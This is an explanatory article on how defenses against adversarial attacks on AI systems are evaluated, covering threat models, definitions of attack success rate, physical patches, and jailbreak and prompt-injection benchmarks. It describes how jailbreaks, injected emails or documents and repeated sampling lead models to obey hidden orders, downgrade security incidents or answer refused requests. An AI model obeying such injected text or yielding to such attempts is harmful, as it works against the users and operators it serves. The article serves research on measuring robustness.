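# Attack success rate and operational robustness: how defenses against adversarial attacks are measured

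## What are adversarial attacks, and what is a defense against them supposed to do?

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make an AI system fail. The system might be an image classifier, the camera software in a car, a chatbot, or an agent (a language model that can act through tools such as email or a web browser). A defense is any measure meant to prevent that failure. Researchers usually judge a defense by the attack success rate, the share of tested cases in which an attack achieves its stated goal.

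Such attacks are possible because developers fit a machine-learning model to a large set of examples instead of writing out its behavior rule by rule. A model that fits ordinary inputs well can still give wrong answers on many unusual ones, and an attacker can search for those inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also covers attacks that corrupt a model during training and attacks that extract private data. Attacks that make a finished model misbehave work through the inputs it receives, and four kinds show the range.

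### Four kinds of attack

The simplest to describe is a slightly altered image file. In the standard illustration, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces, an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. A person sees the same panda, but the classifier labels it a gibbon. In symbols, take a classifier $f$ and a picture $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The attacker looks for an altered picture $x'$ such that

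$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad D(x, x') \le \epsilon,$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two pictures are and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the rules of the test allow. A common choice for $D$ is the largest change to any single pixel.

An attacker who has the model can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the model's error, then shift all the pixels at once in the direction that raises it. Each change is tiny, but the effects add up across thousands of pixels. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) give a toy example in which shifting every input value by 0.5 raises the classifier's probability for class "A" from 12 to 82 percent. This accumulation is one of several explanations for why such attacks work, and researchers have not settled on a cause.

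Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep networks and found that the same altered picture could fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the earlier paper's slow search with a single-step method. They also pointed out that much simpler linear models have the same weakness. Researchers had already fooled linear spam filters in 2004.

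An attacker who cannot edit the image file can change the object in front of the camera instead. One way to do this is with an adversarial patch, a printable pattern that the attacker can stick onto the surface of the target (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*). The usual example is stickers on a road sign that cause a classifier to misread it. People can see the stickers but still recognize the sign.

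Attackers use text to manipulate language models. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model do something its developer has ruled out. For example, when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the user might repeat it inside a story in which the chatbot plays a character without rules. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read while working for somebody else. For example, a stranger might send an email containing an order to forward certain messages to the stranger's address, and an assistant with access to the recipient's mailbox might open the email and carry out the order. The underlying flaw is that a language model receives its instructions and its data together as one stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks like the email example *indirect* prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for a user's own attempts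 to override an application's instructions. The difference between jailbreaks and indirect injections matters for measurement because the user is the attacker in the first and usually the victim in the second.

### The threat model

No defense can stop an attacker who can change a picture without limit. Such an attacker could replace the panda with an actual gibbon, and the classifier should then label it a gibbon. A defense therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the threat model is part of the defense, because without one no experiment could contradict the defender's claim. If a defender claims resistance to changes of up to 1.5 on some measure of distance, an attack that needs a change of 3 provides useful information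 but does not disprove the claim.

The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Sometimes one kind of error matters most, as when the maker of a malware detector worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious. The permitted changes also depend on the task. Most research on images uses a small perturbation budget, which Carlini and colleagues call a highly limited match for real threats, though convenient because it is exact. Changes to malware need not be small, but the altered program must still do its damage. The attacker's resources include money, time, computing power, and the number of queries they can make to the system. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds persistence and physical proximity, which matter a lot when the target is a robot.

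The attacker's knowledge has received the most attention. In a white-box test, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate directly which changes do harm. In a black-box test, the attacker lacks the parameters and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Even so, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade an image classifier, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A transfer attack may need no queries, because the attacker builds a substitute model, develops the attack on it, and then uses that attack against the real target.

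In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the research organization RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model and its training data. They trained a small image classifier to 73 percent accuracy on clean pictures and attacked it under five assumptions about what the attacker knew. With full knowledge of the model, the attack cut accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker with neither the training data nor the design, who had to guess at both and rely on transfer, still cut it to 18 percent. The three cases of partial knowledge fell in between. In this experiment, secrecy preserved ten percentage points of accuracy, but the classifier would have been useless either way. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary with the model and data, both of which they deliberately kept simple.

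Carlini and colleagues think a defender should assume the worst about the attacker's knowledge. They invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a design must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They also note that resistance to a white-box attacker implies resistance to a black-box one, but not the reverse. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues the opposite for detecting intruders on computer networks, because outsiders there cannot see the model or freely query it, there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used the white-box method, and most defenses against it are expensive. The two positions are partly compatible. A white-box test is the right one for a claim that should hold against any attacker, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular operator should pay for the defense.

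### Kinds of defense

In adversarial training, developers generate attacks while the model is learning and add them to the training data with the correct answers attached. Filters, often models themselves, screen a system's inputs or outputs and block whatever looks malicious. Other defenses add random noise to several copies of an input and take the most common answer, so that a finely tuned change tends to lose its effect. Developers can also try to prove mathematically that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's answer on a given input. Finally, designers can limit what a fooled model can do, for instance by requiring a person's approval before the mailbox assistant forwards anything.

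All of these defenses have drawbacks. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, the share of inputs a model handles correctly when nobody is attacking. Filters built from models can themselves be attacked, and formal proofs require a great deal of computation for large networks. Limits on permissions make a system less useful, but they don't depend on the model. For prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues judge that existing measures do not give full protection, and suggest that designers assume such attacks can succeed and plan accordingly.

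### From attacker to harm

That advice rests on a distinction between a fooled model and a harmed user. To get from one to the other, and to fool the model in the first place, an attacker has to complete a chain of five links:

1. gain access to something the system takes in;
2. make an input that should work;
3. deliver it intact;
4. fool the model;
5. make the whole system misbehave as a result.

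*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) uses a finer division, listing twelve attacker tactics from reconnaissance to impact, but five links are enough to show where an attack can fail.

Zhang and colleagues studied a military case in which one side wants to hide a vehicle from aerial cameras whose footage an AI system screens. Altering the image files would require breaking into the other side's computer network, and an intruder with that access could do more serious damage. (For this reason, the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defense the first line of defense against many, probably most, adversarial attacks.) So Zhang's team printed patches, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detection models, and in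 digital trials the attack reduced detection to nearly zero. On the real vehicle, the patches stopped interfering with detection once the drone rose above roughly 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

Even with perfect delivery, the fifth link would still have been a problem. The researchers calculate that with an attack success rate of 99 percent on individual video frames, the system would correctly identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for suitable software to follow it. The test used one Jeep at one site, and two of the models had not been designed for desert terrain, so the altitude figure should not be generalized far. The calculation about video frames applies to any system that can combine repeated observations, provided the correct identifications are spread out over time.

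The chain can also be written as a product. The probability that a single attempt ends in harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5,$$

where each $p$ is the chance of completing one link given that the attacker has completed those before it. With invented numbers: if a laboratory test puts $p_4$ at 100 percent and each of the others is one half, an attempt leads to harm one time in sixteen.

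A laboratory test often measures only $p_4$. The tester already has access, usually has whatever knowledge the attack requires, and feeds the altered file straight into the model, without a camera to capture the input or a vehicle or mailbox to act on the output. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that most researchers call a network robust if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of altered test items. Research on failures of whole systems has developed largely separately from research on fooled models, according to *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Operational robustness, which is how well a defended system keeps doing its job under attack in actual use, covers all five links.

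Some research suggests that laboratory figures overstate the danger. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that attacks from the academic literature may fail in real situations, and that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical for someone who has access. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" cases and found that academics had staged a number of them without malice, and that there was no obvious real attacker who would want to do the same.

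People attack deployed models, often by cruder means than those used in laboratory tests. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of somebody else. They also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images. A defense that scores well against calculated noise may never have been tested against such tricks.

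For language models the chain is often shorter. Text arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it, so the third link, which defeated the patches on the Jeep, gives little protection. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an assistant that sorts security alerts for a company. Without stealing a password or breaking into a server, an attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident so that no human analyst sees it. By the paper's standard, this would count as a successful attack and not merely a wrong output, because the system failed at its purpose, sorting incidents accurately, along a path open to a real adversary.

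### Worst case and average

Ordinary accuracy is an average, the share of inputs drawn at random from some collection that the model gets right. Security depends on the worst case, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of producing even one failure, so in testing the system looks the same as one that never fails, but an attacker who finds the failing input can use it every time.

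For the altered pictures, the two quantities look like this, with $L$ standing for the loss, a number that grows with the model's error, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over pictures:

$$\text{average: } \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x), y)\big] \qquad \text{worst case: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\Big].$$

The second expression still averages over pictures, but for each picture it takes the highest loss that any permitted change can cause. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the first expression is the ordinary error rate, and the second is the error rate against the best attack that the budget allows. Testers can estimate the first from a few hundred or a few thousand samples. The second is usually impossible to compute exactly, because nobody can try every permitted change, so testers run the attacks they have and report robust accuracy, the share of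 inputs a model handles correctly under a given attack. A better attack may lower that share, so Carlini and colleagues emphasize adaptive attacks, which testers design with knowledge of the particular defense.

A model can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems built for accuracy alone tend to do badly under attack, and that hardening a system can reduce its accuracy. For language models, they cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of producing an unwanted behavior, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behavior rare therefore improves the average but not the worst case. They still see value in testing, because finding and closing the easier routes can make an attack require more resources than most would-be attackers are able or willing to commit.

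## What does an attack success rate count?

The attack success rate is a simple fraction:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{successful attacks}}{\text{cases tested}}.$$

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives almost exactly this formula for both image classifiers and language models in its public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The numerator and denominator still need definitions, because the formula doesn't specify whether any wrong answer counts as a success or only the one the attacker wanted, or how to treat inputs that the model gets wrong before any attack. Researchers make different choices on these points, so two papers can report different rates for identical results.

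### One experiment, three rates

Suppose a tester has 1,000 images, and a classifier gets 900 of them right when nobody is attacking, a clean accuracy of 90 percent. The tester then attacks every image. The attack turns 630 of the 900 correct answers into wrong ones, and the other 100 images, which the classifier already had wrong, stay wrong. That leaves 270 correct answers, a robust accuracy of 27 percent. The attack success rate could be any of these:

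| Counted as successes | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 630 correct answers that became wrong | all 1,000 images | 63% |
| 630 correct answers that became wrong | the 900 images the classifier first got right | 70% |
| 730 wrong answers under attack | all 1,000 images | 73% |

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) both define the rate in the way that gives 73 percent. This version equals one minus robust accuracy, so it counts the 100 mistakes that the classifier made without any attack as successful attacks.

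Many studies avoid that by using the 70 percent version. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that combine sound with other inputs, leaves out inputs the model already got wrong so they don't inflate the rate. The same quantity is also called the "fooling rate", and according to *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, it was originally called the "error rate".

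The 63 percent version divides the number of changed predictions by the number of samples tested. *Extending XReason* (2025) gives a network security example in which an attack changed a detector's prediction on 2,821 of 8,853 test samples, or 31.86 percent. This count includes any sample whose prediction changed, even if the first prediction was wrong, so it gives 63 percent in the image example only if none of the 100 misclassified images moves from one wrong label to another.

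Surveys of physical attacks do not agree on a definition either. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) ambiguously describe the rate as a percentage of "positive and total samples", but their equation uses only labels that the model predicted correctly without an attack, which is the 70 percent version. The formula in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) divides successes by the total number of adversarial examples. It would give 70 percent if the tester first discarded the faces that the system already gets wrong, and could give 73 percent if the tester kept them. Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that papers differ on whether the model must be right before the attack.

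### How the rate relates to accuracy

If the tester attacks only the inputs that the model first got right, the quantities fit together exactly, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) shows:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

In the example, robust accuracy is 0.90 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.27. Defined this way, the success rate equals one minus robust accuracy only when clean accuracy is 100 percent, a condition that *RobustBlack* (2024) states.

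A tester who has only the two accuracies, without results for individual images, can estimate the success rate by solving the equation for it. The estimate is slightly too low if the attack accidentally turns some wrong answers into right ones. If that happens to 20 of the 100 misclassified images, accuracy under attack is 29 percent and the estimate is 67.8 percent, although the attack still flipped 70 percent of the correct answers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimate with the true rate for 36 vision models under 19 attacks and found it 3.09 percentage points too low on average. The estimate still ranked the models consistently.

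Sources also use the same name for different measures. The documentation of HEART, a software library for this kind of testing, uses "robust" for performance on all samples and "adversarial" for performance on the samples that the model got right before the attack (HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*). In HEART's terms, the example has a robust accuracy of 27 percent and an adversarial accuracy of 30 percent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* uses "adversarial accuracy" for the 27 percent.

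The 70 percent version isolates the effect of the attack, but its denominator depends on the model, so a defense can lower the rate without making the model more robust. Suppose a defense causes the classifier to misclassify 100 more images even without an attack, and the attack would have flipped all of them anyway. Now 800 images start out right, the attack flips 530 of them, and 270 stay right, as before. The success rate has fallen from 70 to 66 percent, although the defense has protected no additional images and has made the classifier less accurate in ordinary use. This could easily happen in practice, since adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Readers can detect it only if the paper reports clean accuracy next to the success rate.

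In *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021) used the 70 percent version of attack success rate for digital images. They also printed 1,000 attacked images and photographed them from different positions. This changes how many images the classifier would get right even without an attack, which shifts the denominator, so they reported plain accuracy for the photographs. Under their own attack, it was between 5.5 and 10.5 percent. Plain accuracy has a fixed denominator, but it combines errors caused by the attack with errors caused by the printer and camera.

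### Which errors count as successes

An attack's untargeted success rate, which counts any error, can be much higher than its targeted rate, which counts only the error the attacker intended. For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), researchers altered a right-turn warning sign to make a classifier label it a stop sign, and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The classifier labeled it a stop sign in 11 of the 15 photographs, a targeted success rate of 73.33 percent. It also mislabeled the other four, so the untargeted rate was 100 percent. Three of those four errors were "added lane", another warning sign, and the untargeted rate counts them the same as "stop". A coffee mug with stickers had a targeted rate of 71.4 percent and an untargeted rate of 100 percent.

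In physical tests, the researchers also counted a photograph of the altered object as a success only if the classifier correctly identified the unaltered object from the same distance and angle. Otherwise, the angle itself might have caused the error.

Language models can also fail in ways the attacker did not choose. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, tested models that pick from a set of options instead of writing free text. In one test, they added a direct order to the question to select a specific wrong option. A model called Bosun answered wrongly in 14.6 percent of cases but gave the demanded answer in only 7.5 percent. Roughly half of its errors were therefore useless to an attacker who needed that answer, though they would still matter to the user.

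An attack also does not succeed if its change to the input makes the model's new answer correct. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* distinguishes three definitions of an adversarial example, which compare the model's new answer with its old answer, with the correct answer for the original input, or with the correct answer for the altered input. The three definitions nearly coincide for an accurate classifier and tiny changes to an image, but they can differ greatly for text, because replacing a word can change what a sentence means.

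Lan and colleagues tested how much the success rate depends on whether altered text keeps its original answer. They made 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 text samples and had two other language models answer the altered questions without seeing the reference answers. An alteration passed the check only if both models recovered the original answer. On Jev, the model used to develop the attacks, the success rate fell from 69.7 to 36.6 percent when only alterations that passed could count as successes. On a task of choosing the relevant passage, it fell from 98.0 to 20.4 percent. The checking models can be fooled too, so the lower figures probably leave out some real successes, but drops this large still make the unchecked rates hard to trust.

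An overall rate can also hide how often the attacker gets the error they want. In the network study, the detector had labeled 3,058 samples as intrusions, and the attack made 2,044 of them (66.84 percent) pass as normal traffic. It caused only 13.41 percent of the samples labeled normal to be labeled as intrusions. An intruder wants the first kind of error, so the relevant rate is about twice the overall 31.86 percent. Weighting the two classes equally, as *SAIPAS* does with its target classes, would give 40 percent.

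In an extreme case, an attack can leave ordinary accuracy unchanged. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) corrupted 48 of a vehicle classifier's training labels, which made it label 95.7 percent of trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent because trucks made up only about 3 percent of the data.

### What counts as one case

In image classification, a case is normally one image. In *VCR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video classifiers, a case is a whole video that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. The road-sign researchers also filmed signs from a moving car and counted every tenth frame as a case. Abstract stickers on a stop sign succeeded in 84.8 percent of those frames. A car would probably combine several frames before acting, so this figure is not the share of cars that would misread the sign.

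A detector looks for many objects in one picture, so testers usually count objects. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, lists the share of objects that disappear from the detector's output and the increase in reported objects that are not there. What counts as a success depends on the attack. When attackers try to create fake obstacles for a car's laser scanner, a success is a fake obstacle that the system detects, and *Navigating Threats* (2024) gives the rate as the number detected divided by the number placed. The same survey lists collisions per trial as a separate measure.

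*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) counts people, dividing the number the detector missed by the number present. The test simulated clothing with insulating patches that hide body heat. An optimized pattern of patches scored 86.38 percent, and randomly placed patches scored 38.19 percent. Ordinary clothing scored 4.65 percent, because the detector missed some people even without an attack. *AdvScene* (2026) subtracts such benign failures to get the attack gain.

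The thermal results also depend on the detector's confidence threshold, here 0.7. The detector gives each object it finds a confidence score and discards those that score below the threshold. Raising the threshold makes it discard more detections of people, so the attack success rate goes up even though the clothing is the same. An attack success rate for a detector is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

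For jailbreaks of language models, a case is usually a goal, such as one forbidden request that the tester wants the model to fulfill. The rate then also depends on the number of tries allowed for each goal (the attempt budget) and on the judge that decides whether an answer counts. Lan and colleagues show how much the unit can matter even with a few tries. They added four differently worded injections to the material Jev was reading. Individually, the wordings caused errors in 15.2 to 31.6 percent of samples, and the average of 23 percent describes a typical injection. At least one of the four worked on 46.3 percent of samples, which is the share vulnerable to an attacker who can try all four.

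### Success depends on the budget

A success rate for altered images means little without the perturbation budget. Cinà and colleagues call the rate "highly sensitive" to the choice of budget. Suppose an attack with a small budget succeeds on 20 percent of images against defense A and 40 percent against defense B, and a larger budget raises those rates to 90 and 60 percent. If a paper reports only one of these budgets, its choice determines which defense looks better.

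The remedy is to plot success against budget. For each image $i$, let $d_i$ be the smallest change with which the attack fools the model. The height of the curve at budget $\epsilon$ is then

$$S(\epsilon) = \text{share of images with } d_i \le \epsilon.$$

The curve shows the success rate at any budget. The budget at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the median change needed to fool the model. The longer the curve stays low, the larger the changes attackers need. Because testers know only the smallest change they found, the true curve may lie above the measured one, but not below it.

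The choice of denominator also affects where the curve starts. It starts at zero if the tester counts only images that the model first got right. If the tester counts all wrong answers over all images, the curve for the 1,000 images starts at 10 percent, before the attacker has changed anything. For the same reason, Cinà and colleagues warn against comparing the areas under robust-accuracy curves for models with different clean accuracies.

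Carlini and colleagues use the curve to check whether the attack itself is working. Success should rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. If it falls, the attack is probably flawed. The curve should also eventually reach 100 percent, since an attacker with no limit can replace the picture with one of a different object. Even an attacker who can shift each pixel by only half of its full range can turn any picture uniform gray, leaving the classifier to guess. So if a curve levels off at 60 percent however large the budget, the tester should suspect the attack before concluding that 40 percent of the images are safe. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the change needed when an attack has no limit, because its success rate should always be 100 percent.

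The thermal clothing seems to fail the first check. As the number of patches increased from 6 to 12, 24 and 36, the success rate rose from 22.38 to 86.38 percent, but with 60 patches it fell to 83.73 percent. The researchers connect this with an earlier finding that fully insulated clothing has only a weak effect. But every design had to use exactly the given number of patches, so that number was not a budget in the sense of the curve. An attacker allowed up to 60 patches could use 36 and keep the higher rate.

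### How many tests are enough

A success rate from a limited number of tests is an estimate, and small tests leave a lot of room. Suppose an attack fails 50 times out of 50. If its true success rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is

$$(1-p)^{50}.$$

This probability drops to 5 percent when $p$ is about 5.8 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 5.8 percent, but cannot say that it is zero. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. The attack would have to fail 299 times in a row for the bound to fall to 1 percent.

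Published tables contain much smaller samples. In the results of Lan and colleagues, one row on assessing security incidents has at most three samples per model and a success rate of zero for every model tested. Zero successes in three samples is compatible with a true rate as high as 63 percent.

The same problem affects high rates. If an attack works in 18 of 20 trials, the estimate is 90 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 68 to 99 percent. Twenty is a realistic number for physical tests. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 20 trials at each of nine combinations of distance and angle, and concluded that their patch worked better at 1 to 1.5 meters than at half a meter. Differences between single positions need care at this sample size, because a gap at least as large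 as 18 successes to 14 would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time if the true rates were equal. Pooling the three angles gives 60 trials for each distance and a firmer comparison.

For the 630 flips among 900 images, the interval is about 67 to 73 percent, so even with hundreds of images, sampling error is about as large as the gap between the 70 and 73 percent that the two definitions give. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of tests, so halving it takes four times as many. Some papers report intervals with their rates. *Poisoned Acoustics*, for instance, gives 95.7 percent with an interval of 88.4 to 100 percent.

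These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble the cases the tester wants to know about. Video frames are often not independent. In one of the road-sign tests, an 87.5 percent success rate came from frames of two consecutive recordings, and neighboring frames share the same sign, light and camera. A hundred more frames from the same drive would add much less information than a hundred more drives. A confidence interval also doesn't account for a poorly chosen attack. If the tester's attack fails 50 times out of 50, the 5.8 percent bound applies only to that attack, and a better one might succeed every time.

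## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Suppose a research team tests two jailbreaks on the same language model and measures an attack success rate of 65 percent for a new one and 40 percent for an older one. The new jailbreak did better in that test, but it may not be the better jailbreak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that rates like these often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

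Their analogy is a clinical trial in which 65 percent of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40 percent on the standard one. The trial matters because doctors can use it to draw conclusions about future patients. Each percentage estimates the probability of survival in that wider population, and calling the new treatment better is a claim about those probabilities. An attack success rate similarly estimates the probability that an attack achieves a goal drawn from some wider range of goals, given the attacker's resources and a definition of success.

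Two rates can therefore be compared only if the underlying probabilities are answers to the same question, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its probability. A trial would lack coherence if it compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, and it would lack validity if its staff often recorded dead patients as alive. Enrolling more patients would reduce sampling error but fix neither problem.

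### The number of tries

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Let $p$ be the chance that a single try achieves a particular goal. One try fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent, $K$ of them all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

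With $p = 0.01$, the reported rate is 1 percent for one try, about 60 percent for 90 tries and 98 percent for 392 tries, even though the attack is no more likely to succeed on any single try.

The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critique. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They drew eight responses with each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was a success. Against a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the attack scored 0.89. A rival attack, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, scored 0.31, but the testers took only one response per goal from it, at the end of its search.

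Huang's team concluded that their attack was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues reply that 0.89 estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often a single response does. The comparison has the same flaw as the trial that compared two-year survival with three-year survival. The rival attack's search produced an altered request at each of its 500 steps, so the testers could have made the comparison fairer by collecting responses to 392 of those requests.

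### Why the average is not enough

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment to test whether the 49 settings mattered. They used the same 100 requests and drew 49 responses from each setting. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 0.2 in almost every setting, changing only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). But the chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose with temperature.

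The two results fit together because $p$ differs from goal to goal. At a low temperature, the model gives nearly the same response every time, so each goal succeeds almost always or almost never, and extra tries add little. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100 goals have $p = 1$ and the other 80 have $p = 0$. The attack achieves 20 goals whether it gets one try per goal or 49. Now suppose that a higher temperature lowers the 20 easy goals to $p = 0.68$ and raises the 80 hard ones to $p = 0.08$. The average $p$ is still 0.20, but 49 tries per goal achieve about 99 of the 100 goals. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same kind of shift, with many requests becoming less likely to succeed on a given try while others moved from practically zero to slightly above it.

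For $n$ goals with chances $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the expected rate at $K$ tries is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right].$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, warn against putting the average $p$ into the formula for a single goal. For more than one try, this overestimates the success rate whenever $p$ differs between goals. In the low-temperature example, it predicts a rate above 99.9 percent at 49 tries, but the true rate is 20 percent. They also note that the formula doesn't suit attacks that revise each try based on the last response, because those tries are not independent.

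A tester who wants to predict the rate at many tries from the results of a few therefore needs the whole distribution of $p$. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models it with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters. Two Beta distributions with the same average of 0.20 can give very different predictions. With parameters 1 and 4, the expected rate at 50 tries is 93 percent. With parameters 0.1 and 0.4, which put $p$ close to 0 or 1 for most goals, it is 46 percent.

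### Simply asking again

If extra tries alone can raise the rate this much, a sophisticated attack should have to outperform simply repeating the unaltered request. Many studies have not tested this. Junjie Chu and colleagues, for example, compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models and counted a goal as achieved if any of about 50 tries worked, but they sent the unaltered request, their baseline, only once.

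Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline of unaltered requests 50 tries as well. They used Chu's 160 requests and Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, at a temperature of 2.0. The unaltered requests reached a success rate of 0.83. Chu's team had reported 0.88 for the best jailbreak on this model and less than 0.6 for most of the others. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little, and 2.0 is a very high temperature. Still, the result makes it doubtful that most of the 17 jailbreaks did more than repeating the unaltered requests would have.

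Nguyen and colleagues found a smaller effect at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. They sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. With one try per request, their language-model judge had counted no successes. Over 100 tries, it counted at least one success for half of the requests, while an informal manual review found about 42 percent. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep refusing a user who repeats the request.

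The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. In their main benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 harmful requests. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64 percent, and an attack that places it in a fictional scenario scored 32 percent. But the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses per request, while the fictional attack could draw only one. When the researchers limited both to five, the rewriting attack's score fell to 16 percent and the fictional attack's rose to 66 percent. The new rules also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the reversal is not purely an effect of the number of responses. Even with the same number of responses, the two attacks don't take equal effort, because the rewriting attack makes additional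 calls to a model to revise its prompts.

Most attacks also come in several variants, and the choice of variant raises the same problem. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack in which one language model writes prompts against another and can refine them over several rounds. They used three versions of the attacking model's instructions, with 100 goals and the target model Mistral-7B. These are three summaries of the same results:

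| What the rate describes | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three versions | 20% | 59% |
| Best single version | 24% | 69% |
| Goals that at least one version achieved | 48% | 88% |

A paper could accurately report anything from 20 to 88 percent for this attack. As with the four prompt injections that Lan and colleagues combined, the 88 percent applies to an attacker who can try every version, and the average describes a typical version. The 69 percent is harder to interpret because the testers chose the best version using the same 100 goals they scored it on, and it might do worse on new ones. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues treat success on the original goals and on new goals as different quantities.

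Readers often can't tell which quantity a paper reports. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers that used "Top-1" differently. One paper counted a goal as achieved if any variant achieved it, while another reported the success rate of the single best variant. In the table, the first definition gives 88 percent and the second gives 69 percent. They also report that definitions are frequently ambiguous, that the published code often omits the calculation, and that nobody can recompute the rate unless the testers logged every try.

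### Errors by the judge

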